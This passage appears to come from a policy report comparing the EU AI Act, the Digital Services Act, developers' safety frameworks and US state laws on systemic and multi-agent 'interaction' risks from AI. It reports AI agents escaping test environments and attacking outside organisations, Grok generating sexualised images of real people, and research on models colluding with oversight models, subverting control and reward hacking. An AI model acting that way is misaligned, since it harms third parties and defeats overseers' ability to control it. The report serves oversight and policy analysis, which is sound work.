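A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, whose tasks include warning the AI Office of systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a majority of the members to agree, which means at least 31 of the 60. The panel can ask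 the Commission to request any information it needs from a provider.

Nearly all of these are optional powers. The panel "may" send an alert, the Commission "may" request documents and the AI Office "may" test a model. An alert does create one duty, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office must evaluate every alert and process it within two weeks, but it can then close the matter without taking any measures. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage of the Act's preamble in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but while a preamble can help a court interpret a law, it can't make an optional power compulsory.

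The powers also apply to individual models. An alert has to include the contact details of the provider concerned, and Article 92 allows tests of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Nothing in the wording of Articles 90 to 92 forbids a joint investigation, but nobody is obliged to try one. The panel could send one alert about each model and explain that the risk appears when the two interact. The AI Office could then request access to both and connect them.

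Access to the two models would still not be enough in the pharmacy case. The wholesaler and the chain control the agents' settings, which include the rule that divides stock by percentages and the instruction to keep shelves full. The model providers may never have seen these settings. The panel would also have to suspect a concrete risk before it knew which agents were interacting. The Code's chairs doubted that the AI Office had the capacity to anticipate risks, so they called for a foresight unit.

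### Agents that left their test environments

The first known use of these powers concerns a different problem. It followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations in a similar escape from testing.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its requests to providers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI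 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, and that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

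The text offers some support to both sides. Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of models as well as from their sale and use, and under the Code, signatories are also meant to assess risks before release. That would make little sense if the duties began only when a model went on sale. But the exemption is part of the definition, so a model that has never been on the market may not be a general-purpose model in the legal sense. The lawyers' argument is weaker for a test of a model that customers can already buy, because the exemption covers only activities before a model goes on the market.

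This dispute is about when a provider's duty begins. There is little doubt about which provider would have that duty, because each company ran its own agents and tests. The Commission can send each company a list of questions and expect a full account, and each can tighten its own test environment without waiting for the other. By contrast, if the pharmacy shortage happened, the Commission could write to both model providers and receive accurate replies about two acceptable models, but neither reply would have to mention the 30 boxes that the small pharmacy didn't get.

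## The Digital Services Act: one assessment per platform

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, regulates services instead of models. It requires the largest services to assess "systemic risks" whether or not those risks come from advanced technology, so it can cover harms that the AI Act's rules for models leave out. It can even cover a fraud that someone organises on another company's website, but each provider assesses only its own service.

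### The yearly cycle

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission designates a service, its provider must repeat the same steps every year. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators and the Commission work together, describes these steps in its second report on systemic risks.

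Article 34 requires the provider to identify and assess the risks, and Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks whether the provider complies. Article 40 gives researchers a way to obtain data, and Article 42 requires the provider to publish its assessment, its measures and the audit. Before adding a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, the provider must do another assessment and send it to the Commission.

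The Act has no general definition of systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four groups of risks that every provider must consider:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

If pharmacies ordered medicines on a marketplace of this size and its design made a shortage worse, that shortage could count as a risk to public health.

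According to the Board's report, providers look for risks from "the design and functioning of their services and their related systems" and from "the use made of their services". Use includes misuse by outsiders, but the word "their" makes one provider's service the unit of assessment.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales. In May 2026, it decided for the first time that a provider had broken the assessment duty, finding that the marketplace Temu had failed to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site.

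### A fraud spread over several services

Amazon's 2025 risk assessment, which the European Board for Digital Services quotes, describes brokers who trade in fake reviews. They recruit shoppers through websites, social media and encrypted messages, and offer them money or free products in return for reviews on Amazon.

Suppose a kettle has 300 honest reviews that average 3.2 stars. A broker advertises in a social media group and finds 200 people who buy the kettle, give it five stars and get their money back from the seller. The average rises to 3.9. Parts of this fraud pass through several companies' services.

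| Company | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 200 purchases and reviews by real customers | The broker's offer and the refunds |
| Social network | The group and the broker's offer | Who bought the kettle and reviewed it |
| Encrypted messaging service | That people exchange messages | What the messages contain |
| Payment company | 200 small payments | What the payments are for |

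If the marketplace and the social network are both large enough, each must assess its own part. The marketplace has to consider fake reviews and the social network has to consider illegal offers in its groups, but neither has to combine its evidence with the other's.

The Board reports that some marketplaces do so anyway, searching other companies' sites for such offers and working with other providers to remove the people behind them. A marketplace has a commercial reason to do this because customers who can't trust its reviews may shop elsewhere. The social network has less to gain. Researchers could in principle request data from both under Article 40, but matching a person's posts with their purchases would raise privacy problems.

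Political influence campaigns also run across several services. Instagram's 2025 assessment mentions "cross-internet" campaigns by networks of fake accounts. If an organiser runs 40 fake accounts on each of five services, each provider may see only a minor problem. Only someone who compares all five would notice 200 accounts spreading the same false voting date on the same morning. Some providers share data to detect such networks, but progress seems slow. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change in how the assessments published in November 2025 handled risks to elections and public debate.

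A German association of women's counselling centres described a similar problem to the Board, saying that platforms often analyse abuse "solely within the boundaries of the platform environment". Its members find that abusers use digital tools to extend violence or stalking that already exists in a relationship.

A recent case shows how far one company's duty might extend. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026), users saw scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram billions of times, and some of the advertisements used AI to imitate public figures. A click usually led to a fraudulent page where the victim might enter payment details. The Commission objects that Meta didn't study the scammers' tactics closely enough, and suggests that it verify its advertisers and exchange warning signs with trusted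 third parties, including banks.

Meta can still contest these findings. If the Commission confirms them, a provider may have to examine a chain of events that ends outside its platform, and to share what it knows. That would make the single-platform assessment more useful against harm that involves several providers. But the duty would still be Meta's, and the smaller website that hosts the fraudulent page would not have to assess systemic risks.

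### Grok on X: one owner, two systems

The social network X and the chatbot Grok belong to the same corporate group, whereas no company controlled the whole chain in the review fraud. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images of women and children within days (cited in LexisNexis, 2026).

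Making these images isn't an interaction harm, because a chatbot that creates undressed images of a child on request is seriously defective on its own. Their spread comes closer to being one, because it depended on X as well as Grok. A picture does more damage when a social network shows it to thousands of people than when it stays in a private chat.

X had the duty and the means to examine this combination. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and the three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In either case, X should have included Grok in its assessments.

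The European Commission questioned X about Grok in September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts Grok had written that summer, IT-Online reports. On 26 January 2026, the Commission announced a formal investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether X submitted the additional assessment required before launching them. The result was still pending in early December 2026.

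One group could see and change both systems, so separate ownership can't explain what went wrong here. Vergnolle blames the way X defined the scope of its assessment. If a provider can decide which products count as "related systems", it can leave out the product that causes the trouble. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use this case to set clear limits.

### When one law relies on another

A gap between two laws could make such an omission worse. The provider of an advanced model has to assess it under the AI Act, and a very large platform has to assess its service under the Digital Services Act. To avoid duplicate work when a platform contains such a model, Recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble states that the Act's corresponding duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled", because the platform already has to manage its risks. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the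 Digital Services Act doesn't cover "emerge and are identified".

The presumption saves a company from writing two reports about the same danger. But the exception depends on somebody identifying the uncovered risk, and the presumption may remove the need for the assessment most likely to identify it. X's reports left out Grok. If Grok's developer could rely on them to satisfy the AI Act, no assessment under either law would cover the chatbot. It is more sensible to read the presumption as applying only if the platform's assessment includes the model. The recital doesn't state this condition, but it is part of the preamble and can't override the duties in the Act itself.

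The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have relied even more on the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues read the proposal's preamble as leaving all advance checks of such hybrids to the Commission's platform team. But the adopted Omnibus gives the AI Office the incident reports on high-risk systems within very large platforms. The AI Office and the platform team both belong to the Commission, so they can compare evidence more easily than two competing companies could.

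The AI Act might not have prevented the Grok scandal even without recital 118. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce its duties for models, and the risk might not have met the Act's narrow definition, because older image models can produce fake nudes too. The Digital Services Act was already in force and has no such obstacle. The evidence so far suggests that the main problem was how X applied an existing duty, and the gap between the laws was secondary.

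Lawmakers have since added a ban to the AI Act through the Omnibus. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that from 2 December it prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. The ban applies to the AI system, whether or not a platform counts that system as its own. But lawmakers can write such a ban only for a harm they already know about. Vergnolle also questions whether new rules help more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones.

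### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can cause systemic risk in the general sense of the term, and use Grok as an example. Comparing these levels with the duties in the two laws shows where an assessment is missing.

| Level | Example | Closest duty to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| A single model | Hundreds of hiring and lending tools use the same biased model | The AI Act's duty for model providers, if advanced models significantly increase the risk |
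| Several models | Institutions with similarly trained models all sell in a market crisis | None that covers the models together |
| A model and a platform | X's users make and spread images with Grok | The Digital Services Act's duty for the platform |
| A model and an institution | Biased crime predictions decide where police patrol | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, if the use is on its list |

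The pharmacy agents belong to the second level, which also includes failures among many autonomous agents and weaknesses shared by several platforms. The Digital Services Act does little to address this level, because each assessment covers one service.

Even so, Hacker and colleagues argue that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it isn't limited to the most advanced technology and doesn't require an effect on the EU market. For example, if a very large search engine adds a chatbot that invents facts and gives voters false information, the search engine's provider must consider the risk to elections. This is harder to classify as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because more advanced models tend to invent fewer facts. The risk may therefore not be specific to them, even if their errors are more convincing and reach more people.

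The Digital Services Act's openness also has a drawback. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who say that a list without a core definition leaves too much to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. The critics also ask which system a provider has to assess: the whole platform, its recommendations, its advertising or something wider. X's treatment of Grok shows that this question arises in practice.

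Hacker and colleagues propose a combined assessment for platforms with built-in AI. The provider would examine how the AI changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which new risks arise only from the combination.

An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose a chatbot refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests to undress someone, which might look like a good test result. If users make a million such requests a day, it still produces 1,000 images a day. If each image appears in a public reply that 500 people see, the images get 500,000 views a day. A test of the model measures only the refusal rate, while the platform has the figures for requests and views.

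The proposal suits X because the same group holds all three figures. It would be harder to apply if the platform bought its chatbot from another company, but a contract could require the supplier to share its test results. The proposal wouldn't help with the pharmacy agents, since no platform contains both of them and no contract links their model developers.

### The Board's yearly overview

Article 35(2) of the Digital Services Act requires the European Board for Digital Services and the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. This is the closest the Act comes to an assessment across platforms. The second edition, which the Board adopted on 1 July 2026, draws on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines. It also uses audits, advertising archives, research, and evidence from national authorities and campaign groups.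 It includes risks that the providers missed if several independent experts confirmed them.

All the providers reported risks from illegal content. Financial scams, especially in advertisements, and harm to children were among the most prominent risks. Generative AI appears throughout as worsening other risks, for example by producing fake reviews, false endorsements or sexual images. The Board also notes that risks overlap and some campaigns operate on several platforms at once.

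These findings are broad, but most come from what individual companies and outside groups reported. The Board groups the risks by type of harm and most of the countermeasures by type of service. It doesn't trace a campaign from one service to the next, or work out which provider could stop it most easily. The report can therefore miss a risk that arises between two platforms if neither provider noticed it and no outside group had the data.

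The report doesn't create any duties either. It states that providers shouldn't treat it as guidance on how to comply, and it doesn't assess whether they have complied. Article 35(2) also calls for best practices, but the first two editions only describe what providers say they do. The headline of Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* said the first edition had found the platforms' risk management "generally effective". Six months after that edition appeared, the Commission found Temu in breach of its duty to assess risks.

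The report could still have an indirect effect. According to the Digital Services Act's preamble, providers should base their assessments on the best available information. A provider that ignored a danger described in the report would find it hard to argue later that it couldn't have known. The same would apply to cross-platform harms only if the Board described them in enough detail for each provider to recognise its own part. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, goes further and itself assesses risks across the whole sector.

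### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The next editions of the report should also cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot on the list and had 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported the Commission's earlier suggestion that large AI models could fall under the law if they were part of a service already on the list, but ChatGPT was designated in its own right.

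The new duties don't apply immediately. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) expects them to apply to OpenAI by January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

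The change could matter for some interactions between AI systems. Democracy Reporting International, a group that studies elections, told the Board that several chatbots had given false information about candidates and voting when asked ordinary questions. Suppose AI-run accounts on a very large social network spread a false voting date, and ChatGPT finds their posts and repeats the date. OpenAI and the social network would both have to assess risks to elections. Either company could prevent much of the harm on its own, OpenAI by making ChatGPT prefer official sources and the network by removing the accounts.

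But a software firm that sells ordering agents to 2,000 pharmacies will never have 45 million users. Its agents are a different service from ChatGPT even if they run on a model from OpenAI, so the firm won't have to assess systemic risks under this law. The same is true of the firm that supplies the wholesaler's agent.

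## Developers' safety frameworks and the American laws built on them

The firms that sell the pharmacies' agents are too small for the Digital Services Act, but the developer of the model inside an agent may have promised to assess that model. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which explain how they test their most capable models and what they do when a model reaches a specified level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The companies' choices about what to assess have therefore influenced what the law now requires of them.

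### Three frameworks

Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still applied the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the highest danger level for the first time.

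Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of assessment | All its public models and its riskiest internal ones, every three to six months | Each major new model or agent, and major changes to how people can use an existing one | Its most capable models |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control |
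| Trigger for safeguards | A model's abilities or its use reach a threshold | "High" capability before release, "Critical" capability already during development | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Other developers | Anthropic may take rivals' risks into account, and promises to match their safeguards in some situations | OpenAI may relax safeguards after a rival's less protected release | Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry |

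Anthropic's unit of assessment is the widest, because its Risk Reports cover the company's models together, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leads to a decision about one model. But Anthropic's policy concerns only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Agents from several companies might conceivably cause a disaster of that size together, but none of Anthropic's thresholds describes that scenario, and the policy does not call for testing Claude together with another company's model.

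OpenAI sets a similarly high threshold. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a danger closely only if the danger is also plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Interaction harms can easily fail to meet these conditions. A danger counts as measurable only if a test of the model's capabilities closely tracks the harm. The pharmacy orders climb because of how two agents respond to each other, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily score as more dangerous. The shortage also builds over weeks, and the wholesaler could end it by capping orders.

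The 2025 version also dropped persuasion from OpenAI's tracked dangers. One reason was that many problems with persuasive AI need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Many interaction harms need such solutions too, but this reasoning leaves them outside the document in which OpenAI promises to measure dangers and withhold models.

OpenAI's framework does mention one kind of interaction. It lists models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by "colluding with oversight models", as a subject for further research. The collusion would involve a model and the AI that OpenAI uses to supervise it, so OpenAI could investigate both.

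A framework can lead a developer to act on dangers inside a single model. OpenAI found that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made new monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computing, compulsory for its most capable training runs.

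Thresholds can be hard to apply even to a single model. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that such decisions increasingly required more subjective judgement than it would like. A threshold for harm from interactions between two companies' models would be harder to apply, because each company would also be uncertain about the other's model and how customers use it.

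Some companies keep a separate document for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets California's law and the EU's Code. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four areas that the Code makes compulsory. These legal requirements have brought persuasion partly back into OpenAI's published assessments, which suggests that a law naming interaction harms could bring them into assessments too.

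### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds beyond what is already possible with other available models and tools. If a freely available model already gives people dangerous instructions, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little risk. A developer can therefore judge its own model acceptable even when the risk from all models together is high.

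Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a marginal-risk argument, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

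If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small.

OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements only if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The change must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

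The third condition limits a race to the bottom but still allows safeguards to weaken. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 80 per cent. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 85 per cent and still be stricter than the rival. Its model would then let through 15 in every 100 dangerous requests instead of 1. That might add little to the overall risk if attackers could already use the rival's model, but there would be two weakly protected models instead of one.

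Google DeepMind similarly reasons that some safeguards do little for society unless other developers adopt them too, so under its framework, whether it adopts them depends partly on whether others do. Protecting a dangerous model from theft, for example, achieves less if thieves can steal an equivalent one elsewhere.

### Ten developers who all pass

In a hypothetical case, ten developers each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster, assuming for simplicity that the risks add up. Each developer has promised to withhold its model if it adds more than two points to a baseline that includes the other nine models. All ten developers keep their promises, but together their models raise the yearly risk by ten points.

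Each of the ten developers calculates that the risk is nine per cent without its model and ten per cent with it. Each model adds one percentage point, so all ten pass. The calculations are correct, but nobody has decided whether the total risk of ten per cent is acceptable.

The result also depends on how the models' risks combine. The table compares this example with two others, which are also invented.

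| How the models cause harm | Total risk | Risk if one developer withdraws | That developer's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten models has its own one-point risk | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| An attacker needs any one of ten interchangeable models | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Two models cause harm only in combination | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

If the models were interchangeable, all ten developers could truthfully report that they added no risk. Their marginal risks would add up to zero, even though the total remained at ten.

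The last row shows an interaction harm, and there both developers would exceed the two-point limit. A careful marginal-risk analysis could catch a harm that a test of either model alone would miss, because the analysis's baseline includes the other model, but only if the developer measured what happens when the two models interact. Anthropic's policy calls for comparing competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and OpenAI's safety advisers review which rival models have crossed a threshold and what safeguards those models have. Neither comparison shows how the products affect each other.

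The analysis can also miss the harm again. If the pharmacy chain could switch to any of nine other models that inflate orders in the same way, each developer's marginal risk would fall back to zero, even though the shortage would not happen unless the chain used one of these models.

### The defence of marginal risk

Anthropic's main defence is that a single developer can't bring the industry's risk down to a safe level. If a cautious company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example with ten separate risks, a developer that withdrew would at best reduce the total from ten points to nine. If its customers moved to a rival with weak safeguards and this added two points of risk, the total would rise to eleven.

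A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what difference its decision would make, and marginal risk is a sensible measure of that. A strict limit on total risk would require the last of the ten developers to withdraw because of risks the other nine had created. It might also favour whichever companies reached the market first, even if they were the least careful.

Anthropic's policy also contains promises that can raise its standards. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay. It will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost.

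These promises depend on knowing what competitors do. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and OpenAI relies on public evidence about rivals' safeguards. Each developer would also have a commercial interest in the answer it reaches. Even with perfect information, the ten developers would have no common limit on the total.

Anthropic acknowledges this gap. Its policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers, deciding which of them need to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Such a body could set a risk limit for the whole industry. Without one, each company can use marginal risk to guide its own decisions, but no one is responsible for the total risk.

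### California's single-incident test

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have yearly revenues above $500 million.

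Each large developer must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities in its frontier models, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and uses outside assessors. It must publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a new model. It must also assess the risks of using its models inside the company. These duties apply to each developer separately, and each developer's assessment covers its own models. Neither the software firm behind an ordering agent nor the wholesaler has a duty under this law.

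The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
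- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

These numbers are far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the law can cover smaller disasters than the company's framework does. But the law's single-incident wording leaves out harm that accumulates. In the earlier hypothetical case, medicine shortages harmed 5,000 patients a year, a hundred times the law's threshold. The patients fell ill in different towns over many weeks, so it would be hard to describe the shortages as one incident. For the same reason, the law would not cover higher petrol prices spread over millions of purchases.

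A sudden interaction harm could also fall outside the definition. Suppose two companies' agents schedule maintenance on a city's main and backup power lines. Neither has information about the other's work, both lines are off at once, and 60 hospital patients die that night. This is a single incident with more than 50 deaths, but neither agent has helped to make a weapon, committed an attack or a crime, or escaped anyone's control, so removing the words "single incident" from the definition would not cover it.

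The statute also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Another company's AI agent is software, so this exclusion applies to some interactions. It protects a developer whose model happened to be running when an unrelated program failed.

The exception also implies that harm caused by a combination can count if the model's contribution was material. When Jones and colleagues combined a strong model with a weak one to write code with security flaws, the strong model clearly contributed, but it answered only innocent requests and a person directed the work. Such an attack would probably not meet the law's definition, which requires the model itself to carry out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

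The statute also sets no percentage for what counts as a material contribution. If ten models each contributed a tenth of a harm, each developer could argue that its share was too small to be material, much as in the marginal-risk example.

A narrow definition lets a developer plan tests for a short list of dangers and lets a court tell whether it ran them. It can leave some harms that build up slowly to competition and consumer law, and liability for harm to a separate California law, AB 316. But those laws mainly apply after a harm has happened or a company has broken a rule, so they don't make anyone responsible for looking for dangerous combinations beforehand.

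### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments passed in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, including the single-incident wording and the exception for combinations with other software. As in California, large developers have to write a framework for their own frontier models.

The two laws differ more in how the states oversee developers. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York gives 72 hours. California also lets members of the public report incidents. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish a yearly report.

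These offices can compare information from several companies, which no developer can do. From 2027, California's office will also publish a yearly summary of incidents, without naming the companies. If two developers reported incidents that began on the same day, an official could notice and ask whether their models had interacted. But developers must report an incident only if it meets the law's definition, and neither law requires its office to test models together. An official investigating the power cut would first need some reason to suspect the two agents.

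### The White House accord

The newest commitments at the federal level are voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

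Those standards could still call for each safety team to test its models with other companies' agents. The six teams, which share a task and a date, would be a good start for joint testing because their companies supply many of the models that agents run on. But a company can meet both December deadlines without any such testing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside experts already work inside two of the six companies. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to bank examiners who work on a bank's premises. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

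OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their tasks are more specific. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to subvert their own control mechanisms or those of their successors. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

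Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI now presents the narrower programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers making the same complaint. Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily.

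Broader access would help an evaluator find dangers inside the company, but might not reveal a harm between two companies. The pharmacy example shows why. If the chain's agent starts by ordering the 100 boxes it needs, the first four weeks look like this:

| Week | Chain orders | Chain receives | Small pharmacy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 125 | 86 | 34 |
| 3 | 146 | 89 | 31 |
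| 4 | 163 | 92 | 28 |

Suppose an evaluator works at the company whose model runs the chain's agent, and privacy rules allow the evaluator to read the agent's records of orders and deliveries. The agent seems to be gradually overcoming a shortage, since deliveries improve every week. The numbers that show the harm are in the last column, which the agent never receives.

An evaluator at the company that supplies the wholesaler's model might see all three columns, but would have to guess why the chain kept ordering more, since the chain might really have needed more.

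An evaluator inside one company can still do useful work on interaction harms. It could check whether the developer ever tests its model with competitors' models, and run such tests itself through the competitors' public services, as Lee did in the pricing experiments. It could also look for tendencies likely to cause trouble with many partners, such as ordering more whenever a delivery falls short. That search would have caught the pharmacy problem if the evaluator had thought of a wholesaler that divides stock by percentages.

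METR is unusual in working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically and describes it as "entity-based rather than model-specific".

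If two of the companies agreed, METR could use such access to test their models together, but it would have to imitate the settings that the pharmacy chain and the wholesaler had added.

### An argument from inside the industry

Some researchers in this field also think that assessing models is not enough. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), eleven researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, argue in *Position* that governance based on a model's capabilities misses changes that happen after its training.

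Most of their argument concerns improvements to single systems. Users can give a model more computing time for each answer, add tools and other software, or connect it to restricted data. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer can't try every improvement before release, so its tests may underestimate what the model will eventually do.

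Their category of "diffusion effects" is closer to interaction harm. It covers the combined effects of many AI models and systems in wide use, including how they interact. Their examples are correlated failures of a dominant model and problems that cascade through connected systems such as financial markets. Goemans and colleagues write that evaluating a model in isolation can't assess miscoordination, conflict or collusion between agents, and that current frameworks don't account for some effects of these interactions.

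They still want to keep assessments of models. Training the most advanced models costs so much that only a few companies do it, which makes those companies a practical place to apply safeguards. The base model also limits what added tools can achieve, and many of the most impressive systems rely on a model at or near the frontier.

The alternatives also have problems. Rules for whole companies can become box-ticking or favour established firms. There are too many makers of AI products to supervise them all closely, and monitoring through cloud providers raises privacy concerns. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may prove impossible, but think that waiting until the present approach has clearly failed would leave everyone unprepared.

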